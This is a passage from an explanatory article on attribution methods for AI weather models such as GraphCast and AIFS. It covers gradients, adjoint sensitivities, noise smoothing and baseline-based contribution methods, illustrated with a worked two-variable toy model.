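# Attributing AI weather forecasts to their inputs: methods, limits and what they show about learned physics

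## What an AI weather model takes in, and what it means to attribute its forecast

An AI weather model is a neural network that predicts the atmosphere's next state from its present one, using patterns learned from decades of past weather. A physical model makes the same kind of prediction by solving equations of motion, heat and moisture. A meteorologist can in principle trace a physical model's storm forecast to the terms in the equations that produced it, whereas a neural network has no such terms, only millions of fitted numbers. Large physical models are hard to interpret too, however, as Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*.

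Attribution methods score each input to a trained model by how much it influenced a particular forecast. An input here means one variable at one place and height, such as the humidity five kilometres above the Azores. The question of which input mattered most has several meanings, so two correct answers can differ.

### The model as a function

GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, represents one state of the atmosphere with 235,680,480 numbers (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). Its grid covers the globe at a spacing of a quarter of a degree, about 28 kilometres at the equator, which gives 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 points. Each point has five surface variables: temperature, two components of the wind, sea-level pressure and precipitation. It also has six variables for the air above, each given at 37 pressure levels: temperature, two horizontal wind components, vertical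 wind, humidity and geopotential (in effect, the height at which the air has a given pressure). Meteorologists use pressure as a vertical coordinate because it falls steadily with height, from about 1,000 hectopascals near the ground to 500 at roughly five and a half kilometres. Each point therefore has 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 numbers.

GraphCast takes in two such states, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, so a single step has about 471 million input values. It returns one state, six hours ahead. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write models of this kind as

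x̂(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …)

where x(t) is the state at time t, Δt is the time step, f is the neural network and the hat marks a prediction. The network computes a change, which the model adds to the current state.

To forecast further ahead, the model feeds its prediction back in as input, a process called a rollout. After n steps it reaches a lead time of nΔt. A ten-day GraphCast forecast takes 40 steps and less than a minute on one specialised chip. The first step uses two supplied states, the second uses one supplied and one predicted state, and all later steps use only predicted states. Today's humidity can therefore affect the forecast for day ten only through the predicted states in between.

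### Where the numbers come from

No one measures the atmosphere on a regular grid, so weather centres estimate its full state by combining observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with a short forecast from a physical model. *From observations to forecasts* (2026), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes this procedure, called data assimilation. The next forecast starts from the resulting best estimate, called an analysis. A reanalysis extends the same idea to past decades. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis.

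Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They adjusted the network's 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the ERA5 states, over rollouts that lengthened from one step to twelve. Beucler and colleagues explain that when several futures are plausible, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is their average. Such a model's forecasts are therefore smoother than real weather, and attributing one means explaining something close to an average over possible outcomes.

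AI weather models thus depend on physical models twice, for their training data and for their starting state. ECMWF is testing a prototype that reduces this dependence by taking in observations directly. A recent upgrade to ECMWF's physical model, which also changed the analysis, showed how much the starting state can matter. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when the older version of ECMWF's AI model started from the new analysis, its errors in near-surface temperature grew by up to 20%. ECMWF had to train the next version further on the new data. A score for "humidity at this point" is therefore a score for an estimate that a physical model helped to make, and two analyses of the same morning may give different estimates.

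### Operational use in 2026

Weather services brought these models into daily operation during 2025. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) became operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). On 1 July, ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026, it put the second version of both into service and upgraded its physical model (ECMWF, 2026). At the same time, it stopped its experimental runs of four outside models, including GraphCast.

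According to its *Change Log*, the American weather agency NOAA introduced its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System in December 2025. The system is GraphCast with further training on NOAA's own data. NOAA also runs an ensemble that combines AI and physical forecasts. *WP-MIP*, an international comparison of forecast models (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), lists AI models from six weather centres. The Canadian, Japanese and American models follow GraphCast's design, and five of the six were trained on ERA5.

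Weather services still need physical models. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues note that the AI models produce only some of the fields these services need and tend to make tropical cyclones too weak. All six AI models also show too little wind energy at scales below about 2,000 kilometres. Some centres now run hybrids, in which an AI forecast steers the large-scale flow of a physical model and the physical model calculates the rest.

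### Why forecasters want to know what a forecast rests on

A forecaster has to decide whether to believe a forecast before the weather arrives. Average accuracy over past years helps, but gives limited guidance on an unusual storm. In McGovern (2025), American forecasters worried that AI models would miss rare events because the training data contained too few of them, that people would rely on the models in conditions they don't suit, and that some colleagues would not feel confident using a black box. The underlying question, as Higgs (2026) puts it, is whether a model does the right thing for the right reasons.

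Researchers at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea, and the country's national meteorological institute ran user studies to find out what explanations should contain. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) lists three requirements: the model's record in different kinds of rainfall, its reasoning, and the confidence of its output. Such explanations increased users' trust and helped them make decisions. These benefits are a reason to provide explanations, but they don't show that the explanations were correct, and a wrong explanation that increases trust does harm.

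Other groups want different things from the same methods. Developers look for faults they can fix. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction*, also hope to learn about the atmosphere from relationships the models have picked up. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues report that regulators are starting to require explanations for operational systems. The public also has doubts about AI forecasts. In a survey described in the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, around 80% of respondents would be confident basing decisions on a physical forecast, against around 40% for an AI forecast. The Met Office does not yet use AI models routinely, so most respondents had little experience of the AI forecasts they were judging.

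### A toy model

A model with two variables is small enough to work through by hand. Let w stand for wind and q for moisture, in arbitrary units. One step takes them to

w' = 0.8w + 0.1q²

q' = 0.5q

The wind loses a fifth of its strength at each step and gains some from moisture, loosely as a storm gains strength from condensing water vapour. Half of the moisture disappears. The second step applies the same rule to the results of the first, as in any rollout:

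w'' = 0.8(0.8w + 0.1q²) + 0.1(0.5q)² = 0.64w + 0.105q²

Starting from w = 10 and q = 4, the wind falls to 9.6 and then 8.08, while the moisture falls to 2 and then 1.

### The target quantity, the gradient and the Jacobian

The question "What influenced the forecast?" has a definite answer only once someone chooses which part of the forecast to explain. Attribution methods generally explain a single number computed from the output, called the target quantity. It might be the mean wind energy over the Bay of Biscay two days ahead. In the toy model, it is the wind after two steps. The choice matters because, as Higgs and colleagues show, combining several outputs into one number can hide which of them an input affects.

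The gradient of the target quantity is a list with one entry per input. Each entry gives the change in the target per unit of a very small change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. The Jacobian is the same information for every output at once, a table with one row per output and one column per input. For one step of the toy model it reads:

| Output | Per unit of w | Per unit of q |
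|---|---|---|
| w' | 0.8 | 0.2q |
| q' | 0 | 0.5 |

The zero means that wind has no effect on the next step's moisture. The entry 0.2q increases with the moisture already in the air, from 0 in dry air to 0.8 at q = 4. A nonlinear model's Jacobian therefore depends on the state of the weather and is different for every forecast.

For one step of GraphCast, the table would have about 236 million rows and 471 million columns, or some 10¹⁷ entries. Nobody computes it in full, and a single target quantity doesn't require it, because backpropagation, the procedure developers already use to train neural networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the model. Adjoint models have long done the same for physical models, though they take a lot of programming work. *GeoXplain* (2026) describes a tool that does this for Aurora, another AI weather model. Aurora also takes in two successive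 states, but the tool reports scores only for the later one, because preliminary tests gave more interpretable maps that way. This is a reasonable simplification, but the maps may leave out influence that runs through the earlier state.

### Four questions

Suppose a forecaster asks which input mattered to the toy forecast of 8.08.

Attributing a forecast to an input can mean measuring how the forecast would respond to a small change in that input. This response is the sensitivity, given by the relevant entry of the gradient. For the two-step wind, the sensitivity is 0.64 per unit of initial wind and 0.21q, or 0.84, per unit of initial moisture, so moisture has the larger effect per unit. This kind of attribution is useful for finding where a small error in the analysis would change the forecast most.

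The forecaster may instead want to know how much of the forecast each input accounts for. That is its contribution, and it only has a value relative to a baseline, a reference input state with which to compare. Against a baseline of no wind and no moisture, the initial wind accounts for 6.4 of the 8.08 and the moisture for 1.68. Now the wind is ahead by a wide margin, in the same model and the same forecast. Both rankings are right. Higgs and colleagues found the same kind of split in a neural network that forecasts a simple chaotic system, and concluded that the families of methods answer distinct questions and do not approximate one true explanation. (They keep the word "attribution" for contributions. Here it covers any score of influence.)

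A model can use an input without needing it. Setting the moisture to zero lowers the toy forecast to 6.4, so this model uses moisture. But suppose that in all past weather q had equalled 0.4w, as it does in the example. A model that took in wind alone could then compute 0.64w + 0.0168w² and make exactly the same forecasts. Higgs and colleagues describe a similar case with real data, a 2022 air-pollution model by Kim and colleagues. A small subset of the inputs carried about 80% of the total score, and a model retrained on that subset lost no significant skill. This shows that those inputs are enough for a good forecast, but not whether the model uses them in a physically correct way or whether a different subset would have done as well.

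All three readings concern inputs and outputs, not training examples. Tracing a forecast back to the past storms that shaped the model's parameters is a different problem with its own methods. A forecaster may also want to know the mechanism by which an input acts, meaning the chain of intermediate processes that leads from the initial state to the later one. In the toy model, moisture adds its 1.68 by two routes. It strengthens the wind in the first step, and 1.28 of that gain survives the second. The remaining moisture then adds another 0.4. A forecaster could not work out this split from either the sensitivity of 0.84 or the contribution of 1.68.

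Whether a model has learned the physical mechanism behind its forecast may be the question that matters most to weather services. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, say that identifying the underlying meteorological mechanism is as critical in forecasting as accuracy. This question is also the hardest to answer from scores on inputs. In a real storm, moist air rises, its vapour condenses, the released heat lowers the pressure below and the winds strengthen. Humidity would get a high score in a neural network that had learned this chain, but it might also get one in a network that had learned only that storms tend to deepen where the air is humid.

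## Sensitivity: how the forecast would respond to a small change in an input

The sensitivity of a target quantity J to an input xᵢ is the derivative ∂J/∂xᵢ, that input's entry in the gradient. A sensitivity map plots these derivatives for one variable at one height. Each point shows how J would respond if the value there were slightly higher and all other inputs stayed the same. Machine-learning researchers usually call this a saliency map. Meteorologists drew such maps from physical models for many years before AI weather models existed, and most of what they learned about interpreting them still applies.

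### Computing the gradient

The first step is to choose a target. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that forecasts the weather over France hour by hour on a 2.5-kilometre grid. To explain a rain forecast for Paris, the paper takes as its target the average predicted rain in a box around the city. It then computes the gradient of that average with respect to one input field, the west–east wind at 250 hectopascals, roughly ten kilometres up.

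Any other differentiable formula could replace the average. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) gives the position of a cyclone's centre as an example that is not differentiable, because a program finds it by comparing pressures at pairs of points and choosing the lower. The choice of formula also affects the answer. Higgs and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Kleist and Morgan that used several targets for the same badly forecast snowstorm on the American east coast, including the forecast error, the rotation of the low-level wind and vertical motion. Each target has its own sensitivity map.

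Next the model runs the rollout forward, and the chain rule then works backward from the target through every step:

∂J/∂x₀ = M₁ᵀ M₂ᵀ … Mₙᵀ ∂J/∂xₙ

Here x₀ is the initial state and xₙ the final one. Mₖ is the Jacobian of step k, evaluated at the state where that step starts, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. The software multiplies from right to left, so it carries a single list of numbers backward and never has to write out a whole Jacobian.

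In the toy model, J is the wind after two steps. The forward run goes from w = 10 and q = 4 to w' = 9.6 and q' = 2. The second step starts with a moisture of 2, so the moisture entry in its Jacobian is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. One unit of wind after the first step therefore adds 0.8 to J, and one unit of moisture adds 0.4. The first step starts with a moisture of 4, where one more unit adds 0.8 to the wind and 0.5 to the remaining moisture. Together the two steps give:

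sensitivity to initial wind = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

sensitivity to initial moisture = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.84

The backward pass adds the sensitivities along moisture's two routes and returns only the total. In doing so, it also computes the target's sensitivities to the state part-way through the forecast, such as the 0.8 and 0.4 above. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) uses these intermediate values to follow sensitivity through time.

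Changing one input at a time and rerunning GraphCast would take about 471 million forecasts. The backward method takes one forward run and one backward run, but it needs a lot of memory because the backward run reuses intermediate values from the forward run. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) gives this memory requirement as the reason for using a coarser GraphCast with a one-degree grid. Vonich and Hakim (2024) also used the one-degree version in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*. With 13 pressure levels, that version represents a state with about 5.4 million numbers instead of 236 million. Both papers' results describe the coarser model, and the quarter-degree version may behave differently.

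### Units, normalisation and sign

A sensitivity has the units of the target divided by the units of the input, so sensitivities to different variables are hard to compare. Errico computed sensitivities for a 24-hour forecast of a rapidly deepening cyclone in February 1982, with the average rotation of the air in the lower half of the atmosphere as the target. At the most sensitive points, a change of 1 kelvin in temperature had about the same effect as a change of 0.0006 kilograms of water vapour per kilogram of air, and nine times the effect of a change of 1 metre per second in wind. Whether wind mattered less than temperature depends on whether 1 metre per second is as large a change for wind as 1 kelvin is for temperature.

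One remedy is to multiply each sensitivity by the typical variability of its input. If the toy model's wind typically varies by 5 and its moisture by 2, the scaled sensitivities are 0.64 × 5 = 3.2 for wind and 0.84 × 2 = 1.68 for moisture. Wind therefore has the larger effect per typical change, even though moisture has the larger effect per unit.

With neural networks, this scaling is often automatic, because developers usually standardise each input variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ. The gradient with respect to a standardised input is σ times the gradient with respect to the original input. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) prints both scales on its maps, because physical units suit comparison with a physical model and standardised units suit comparison between variables.

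The right scale depends on the question. A forecaster worried about errors in the analysis should multiply each sensitivity by the typical error in that input. If those errors were 0.5 for wind and 1 for moisture in the toy example, the scores would be 0.32 and 0.84, and moisture would again score higher. A single global standard deviation is also a poor guide to what is normal locally, because a temperature change that is routine in Canada would be very unusual in Barbados.

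The grid also affects the map. Errico recommends dividing each sensitivity by the mass of air in its grid box, since a change to a large box alters more of the atmosphere and so tends to have a larger effect. On a regular latitude–longitude grid, boxes at 60 degrees north have half the area of those at the equator, so an uncorrected map tends to understate influence at high latitudes.

The sign of a sensitivity shows whether raising the input would raise the target (positive) or lower it (negative). Neighbouring areas often have opposite signs. Errico tested this with moisture in the lowest levels of the 1982 forecast, adding 0.001 kilograms per kilogram where the sensitivity was positive and removing the same amount where it was negative. The adjoint estimate of the change in rotation was about 14% of the forecast value. Adding that amount everywhere in the area gave an estimate one-seventh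 as large, because the positive and negative areas largely cancelled. Stronger contrasts in moisture would therefore have intensified this storm much more than extra moisture everywhere, and a map of absolute values would not have shown this difference.

### The same object as an adjoint sensitivity

Suppose that a physical model turns an initial state a into a final state b, and let M be its Jacobian. A tangent-linear model carries a small change δa forward through the forecast, and an adjoint model carries a gradient backward:

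δb = M δa

∂J/∂a = Mᵀ ∂J/∂b

In the toy model, adding 0.1 to the initial moisture raises the forecast wind by 0.08 and the forecast moisture by 0.05 after one step, and the wind by 0.084 after two. This tangent-linear calculation gives the effect of one change on every output. A sensitivity map requires the effect of every possible small change on one target, which an adjoint calculation gives.

The adjoint equation is the chain rule applied to the whole forecast, so backpropagation from a target to the inputs computes an adjoint sensitivity. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, equate the Jacobian-vector product of machine-learning software with the tangent-linear model, and the vector-Jacobian product with the adjoint. Hakim (2026), in *Using Adjoints of AI-based Weather Models to Study Predictability and Extreme Events*, calls the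 gradients of AI models adjoints.

Running an adjoint takes little computing time; Errico's took about as long as one ordinary forecast. Writing one is laborious, because a programmer has to go through the forecast model's code line by line and derive the matching backward operation. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) counts 376,578 lines of code for FV3, NOAA's atmospheric model, and 5,417 for GraphCast. Software that automates the writing of adjoints existed by 1997, but it could produce incorrect or slow code. Physical models also contain switches, such as rain that forms only once the air is saturated, and Vonich and Hakim note that developers must decide how the adjoint should treat them. Many adjoints leave out some of the heating processes, which makes their gradients approximate. A neural network consists of simple operations with known derivatives,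 so the software that trains it already contains its adjoint.

Developers can rewrite physical models to give them the same convenience. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026) describes a version of a regional physical model that supports backpropagation through 100 time steps. The model's gradients differed from the effects of actual small changes by a median of 2.6% to 10.1%, depending on the variable and the size of the change. Part of the discrepancy comes from abrupt switches in the model's physics, and the developers plan to replace those parts with smooth neural networks.

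An AI model's adjoint describes the model's own sensitivities, which match the atmosphere's only as far as the model behaves like the atmosphere. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) mentions an early study that found unphysical behaviour in the tangent-linear and adjoint models of GraphCast and of NeuralGCM, a hybrid of a physical model and a neural network.

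### What "no linearity assumption" means

The main weakness of adjoint models is that they linearise the forecast, which, according to Vonich and Hakim, limits them to lead times of less than about five days. Several papers present AI gradients as free from this weakness. Baño-Medina and colleagues write that backpropagation "does not assume linear perturbation growth". *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) makes the milder claim that the method needs no explicit linearisation.

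Nobody has to write a linearised version of a neural network to compute its gradient, and the gradient includes all of the network's processes. But it still gives only a linear approximation, as any derivative does. Backpropagation and an adjoint model both linearise around a full nonlinear forecast, so a single gradient from an AI model is as local as a single gradient from an exact adjoint.

In the toy model, raising the initial moisture q from 4 to 4.4 adds 0.353 to the forecast wind, close to the gradient's estimate of 0.336. Raising it from 4 to 8 adds 5.04, while the gradient gives only 0.84 × 4 = 3.36. The estimate is too low because the effect of moisture grows with the square of q, and the gradient at q = 4 does not measure that curvature.

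Recomputing the gradient partway through a large change improves the prediction. If an analyst raises the moisture to 6, computes a new gradient there and then goes on to 8, the two predictions add up to 1.68 + 2.52 = 4.2, which is closer to 5.04. Vonich and Hakim use this approach on a large scale to search for initial conditions that reduce forecast error, with up to 100 rounds of forecast, gradient and small adjustment. Although each gradient is local, such a search can follow a nonlinear response far from its starting point. Others have proposed similar searches with adjoints of physical models, but the computation needed to rerun those forecasts has usually limited researchers to a single pass. AI models run faster, which makes repeated passes more practical.

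The reliability of a single gradient depends on the weather, the size of the change and the lead time. When Errico put the moisture changes of the 1982 case into the full nonlinear model, the adjoint estimate was off by 17%, which is good for a process involving condensation. His rule of thumb was that such estimates can be trusted for up to three days for large-scale weather without moist processes, and for much less where rain matters. For an AI model, Baño-Medina and colleagues compared the effects of adding and subtracting the same small perturbation in a 36-hour forecast of the 2010 cyclone Xynthia. The two responses were almost equal and opposite, which suggests that the model was still close to linear at that range. The claim that gradients are useful beyond five days needs separate evidence because, as Beucler and colleagues point out, chaos still limits gradients from neural networks.

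### An early example: London and Hawaii

Rasp and Thuerey (2020), in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*, computed saliency maps for an early neural weather model. Its coarse grid had points about 600 kilometres apart at the equator, and it predicted the weather several days ahead in a single step instead of a rollout. The targets included the temperature about 1.5 kilometres above London and above Barbados. Rasp and Thuerey stressed that their maps show sensitivities, not contributions.

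The maps looked sensible when averaged over many forecasts. The region that influenced the London forecast extended further west at longer lead times, as expected where weather systems travel eastward. The region that influenced the Barbados forecast was more circular, consistent with the calmer weather there. Geopotential at 250 hectopascals had an especially large effect, which fits the known influence of the upper troposphere on weather a few days later.

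The sensitivities of single forecasts looked less physically plausible. In a three-day forecast from January 2017, significant sensitivities stretched from London across the Atlantic and North America to Hawaii, although studies with physical models suggest that a disturbance takes five or six days just to cross the Atlantic. Rasp and Thuerey attribute this to correlations the network learned. If a pattern over eastern North America affects Europe three days later, and often occurs together with a pattern over the eastern Pacific, the network may use both. Its design allowed this, because its layers together could connect points on opposite sides of the globe.

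Some later models restrict how far information can travel. GraphDOP, the ECMWF prototype that takes in observations directly, passes information only within a limited window at each layer. Laloyaux and colleagues examined its forecasts for 8 November 2022, when the remains of Hurricane Martin reached Ireland. They mapped how sensitive the predicted surface pressure there was to satellite measurements of water vapour. For the 24-hour forecast, the most influential measurements lay slightly west of Ireland, around the storm. For the 48-hour and 72-hour forecasts, they lay further west, around several low-pressure systems. A meteorologist would expect this pattern, but Laloyaux and colleagues say their explanation of how the model produces it is partly speculative.

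### Noise, smoothing and averages

These maps are still hard to read on the fine grids of 2026. *A Framework for Explainable AI in Weather Forecasting* (Essafouri, Seznec and colleagues, 2026), presented at the annual meeting of the European Geosciences Union (EGU), reports maps for the French regional model. They fluctuate strongly from one grid point to the next and look little like weather systems. Over five hourly steps, the non-zero values also spread over an ever wider area. Some of this spread is physically correct, because air from farther away has time to arrive. The point-to-point noise is a known property of deep networks, whose gradients can change sharply between very similar inputs.

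The usual cure comes from image recognition. SmoothGrad adds random noise ε to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients:

G = (1/N) Σ ∇J(x + εᵢ)

On weather maps this mostly blurs the noise, and the WassersteinGrad paper offers an explanation: the added noise moves the map's features as well as changing their strength, so averaging the maps point by point smears the features out. With noise that worsened the forecast by less than 1%, the centre of the map shifted by 10 to 15 kilometres on average, or four to six grid points. In a five-hour rollout, the shift reached about 115 kilometres.

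Two common components of neural networks could cause the shift. Some layers keep only the largest value in a small window, and noise can change which point has the largest value. Attention layers compute how much each location draws on every other, and noise can change those amounts too.

WassersteinGrad replaces SmoothGrad's point-by-point average with one that can shift features. If two maps each have one bump, in slightly different places, an ordinary average has two bumps of half the height, while WassersteinGrad produces a single bump in between. It takes about twice as long as SmoothGrad. In tests on 100 heavy-rain events around Paris, its maps changed much less under added noise. Its faithfulness score was only slightly higher, at 0.762 against 0.757 for SmoothGrad at five hours, with standard errors of about 0.016.

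The displacement may also not be an error. A nonlinear model's gradient depends on its input, so each noisy input may give the correct map for slightly different weather. Independent noise at every grid point is also unrealistic, and the EGU poster lists this as a limitation because such noise can violate conservation of mass. Noise that resembles real analysis errors would be a more useful test.

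Models that take in two successive states raise another problem. GeoXplain, the tool for Aurora introduced earlier, reports scores only for the later state. Rasp and Thuerey's results give this some support, since the current state mattered far more to their network than the states six and twelve hours earlier. But suppose that a model extrapolates the recent trend:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + 0.9[x(t) − x(t − 1)]

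The forecast's sensitivity is 1.9 to the later state and −0.9 to the earlier one. An analysis error that is the same at both times would therefore change the forecast by 1.0 per unit. A sensitivity map for the later state alone would overstate the error's effect by almost a factor of two.

Averaging over many forecasts makes maps cleaner, but positive and negative sensitivities can cancel. If an input has a sensitivity of 0.8 on one day and −0.8 on another, the mean is zero and the mean absolute value is 0.8. Rasp and Thuerey used absolute values to find the region that influences London, and signed means to find a pattern of alternating positive and negative influence across the Atlantic. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) averages magnitudes over several years, which shows where forecasts are generally sensitive but not in which direction. WassersteinGrad also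 takes absolute values, because its method of moving features only works with positive amounts. One variant restores the sign by multiplying the result by the original gradient.

An average gradient can also stop being representative at long range. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) compares gradients from twelve weather states. Each gradient has five numbers, one for the strength of intervention in each of five bands. A single gradient pointed about 5.5 degrees away from the mean of the twelve at 7 days and about 9 degrees away at 14 days. At 28 days the angle was 41 degrees, and eight of the twelve gradients had the opposite sign from the mean for at least one band.

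### Compact explanations and interactive maps

The EGU framework reduces each noisy map to an ellipse. It treats the score Aᵢ at each grid point Pᵢ as a mass and computes the centre of mass:

P̄ = Σ AᵢPᵢ / Σ Aᵢ

The spread of the mass around this centre determines the ellipse's size, direction and elongation. The ellipse is scaled so that it would contain 95% of the mass if the scores formed a bell-shaped hill. Earlier work drew rectangles around important regions, but rectangles give little information about direction.

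For one-hour rain forecasts in Paris, Essafouri and colleagues report ellipses for the west–east wind at four heights, all centred about 40 to 50 kilometres south-west of the city. Their relative area falls from 0.37 at 250 hectopascals to 0.27 at 500, 0.15 at 850 and 0.10 at ten metres above the ground. They interpret this as a sign that the network has learned the vertical structure of the atmosphere, where features higher up have a broader reach. The result is consistent with that interpretation, but it covers only one city and one hour ahead. The ellipses also don't show whether more wind means more rain, because mass cannot be negative. If two separate regions influence the forecast, the ellipse's centre may lie between them, in an area that has no influence.

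*GeoXplain* keeps the full map and makes it easier to explore. A user chooses an output of Aurora, such as humidity at 850 hectopascals averaged over a box around Zurich, and selects the input variables. The tool computes the output's gradients with respect to those inputs in one backward pass and draws them on a map or globe, where the user can also overlay the weather. For a rollout, it traces each later forecast back to the original input, so the user can see how the influential regions move as the lead time grows. It also offers contribution methods, but for rollouts it leaves out those that need many separate forecasts.

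As an example, the developers applied a contribution method to a humid day in July 2024. In the first six-hour step, the temperature south-east of Zurich and near Lyon influenced the humidity forecast. At longer lead times, the strongest influence moved to western France and northern Spain, and the wind overlay showed a steady flow from there towards Zurich. The developers call the pattern meteorologically plausible but warn that visual agreement alone does not establish a physical mechanism. They have not yet evaluated the tool's design with weather scientists.

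### Gradients through generative models

Some newer models, known as diffusion and flow models, return a different forecast each time because they start from random noise, which they turn into a weather state over many calls to a neural network. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025) consider ordinary backpropagation infeasible because the chain of calls is too long. They instead use the adjoint state method, which treats the removal of noise as a continuous process and follows it in reverse.

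Let X be the partly noisy state, c the conditions given to the model, u the network's rule for changing X, and q the target quantity. The method solves three equations together, from the finished state at t = 0 back to pure noise at t = T:

dX/dt = u(X, t, c)

da/dt = −a ∂u/∂X

dw/dt = −a ∂u/∂c

The quantity a starts as the gradient of q with respect to the finished state, and at each later point it is the sensitivity of q to the partly noisy state. The conditions c affect every call to the network. The quantity w starts at zero and adds up these effects, so its final value is ∂q/∂c, the sensitivity of q to the conditions.

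The gradient is only meaningful if the starting noise is held fixed. Otherwise the effect of a small change in the conditions would be mixed up with the difference between two random outcomes. Each gradient therefore describes one possible outcome, and an analyst who wants the sensitivity of the expected weather has to average the gradients over many draws of the noise. A model trained to minimise squared error already forecasts something close to the average, so a single gradient through it is closer to that sensitivity.

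Dobra and colleagues applied the method to Climate in a Bottle, a diffusion model that generates atmospheric states for a given date and pattern of sea surface temperature. The model does not forecast from an initial state, but the method suits flow models in general. They first compared the gradients with changes in the model's output. The typical discrepancy was 0.76 watts per square metre for the sunlight reflected from a small area of the North Atlantic.

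They then computed how sea surface temperatures affect the planet's overall radiation balance, averaged over 2,536 dates between 1971 and 2020. In most oceans the sensitivities were about the same size as in earlier results from physical climate models, but in the Pacific they were ten to a hundred times larger. This may be because the model relies heavily on the day of the year, which changes along with the sea temperature, so the gradient for temperature alone gives only part of the response.

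## Contribution: how much of the forecast an input accounts for, compared with a baseline

A sensitivity is a slope at one point, and the slope can be zero for an input that has made a large difference to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the function returns 1 there and would return 0 for an input of 0. Similarly, if a weather model's rain forecast stopped increasing once the air was moist enough, the forecast would have no sensitivity to moisture in the wettest part of a storm.

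Contribution methods compare the forecasts from two whole input states, the actual state x and a baseline x′. If J(x) and J(x′) are the values of the target quantity in those forecasts, each input's contribution is its share of the difference J(x) − J(x′).

In a linear model there is only one sensible way to divide this difference. If J = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, the contribution of input i is aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), while its sensitivity is aᵢ. An input with a high sensitivity contributes nothing if its value equals the baseline value. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that the more familiar answer, aᵢxᵢ, is correct only for a baseline of zero. Contributions therefore depend on a baseline even in a linear model, not only in a complex neural network.

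In a nonlinear model, the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast can be divided among the inputs in several ways. Four methods are in common use, and they can give different results even with the same baseline.

### Input×Gradient

The simplest method multiplies each input by its sensitivity:

Cᵢ = xᵢ × ∂J/∂xᵢ

The toy model starts from a wind of w = 10 and a moisture of q = 4. The sensitivity of the two-step wind is 0.64 to the initial wind and 0.84 to the initial moisture. Multiplying each input by its sensitivity gives contributions of 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 for wind and 4 × 0.84 = 3.36 for moisture. These add up to 9.76, but the forecast is 8.08.

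The whole excess comes from moisture. Input×Gradient uses the slope at the actual state as if it held down to zero. The effect of moisture grows with the square of q, so its slope is 0.84 at q = 4 but 0 at q = 0, and averages 0.42 over that range. The method therefore attributes to moisture twice its true contribution. If a function levels off, the method attributes too little to the input, or nothing.

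Its advantage is cost, since it takes no more computation than a sensitivity map.

Input×Gradient implicitly uses a baseline in which every input is zero, because its formula is a linear estimate of J(x) − J(0). The meaning of zero depends on how the developers prepared the data. For temperatures in kelvins, it would be absolute zero everywhere. For standardised inputs, zero is the mean, and Higgs and colleagues note that the scores then explain departures from the forecast for the mean state. The mean state is often a reasonable baseline, but it is still a choice. If the developers subtracted one global mean from each variable, an ordinary winter day in Siberia would count as a large departure.

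If the toy model's mean state were w = 8 and q = 3, Input×Gradient on standardised inputs would give 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 for wind and 1 × 0.84 = 0.84 for moisture. These add up to 2.12, while the true difference between the two forecasts is 2.015. The error is much smaller than before because the slope changes less over a shorter distance.

With a zero baseline, an input that is exactly zero always gets a score of zero. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that this can hide something important. For example, if a storm failed to develop because the air was completely dry, the dry air would get a score of zero.

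### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to correct the error that comes from using a single slope. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual state and averages the gradient along the way:

Cᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂J/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual state. In practice, the analyst takes evenly spaced states along the line, runs the model forward and backward from each one, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the input's actual and baseline values.

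With a zero baseline, four states are enough to calculate moisture's contribution in the toy model. At q = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the slopes are 0.105, 0.315, 0.525 and 0.735. Their average is 0.42, and multiplying it by the moisture value of 4 gives a contribution of 1.68. The slope for wind is 0.64 everywhere, so its contribution stays at 6.4. The two contributions now add up to 8.08, the whole forecast.

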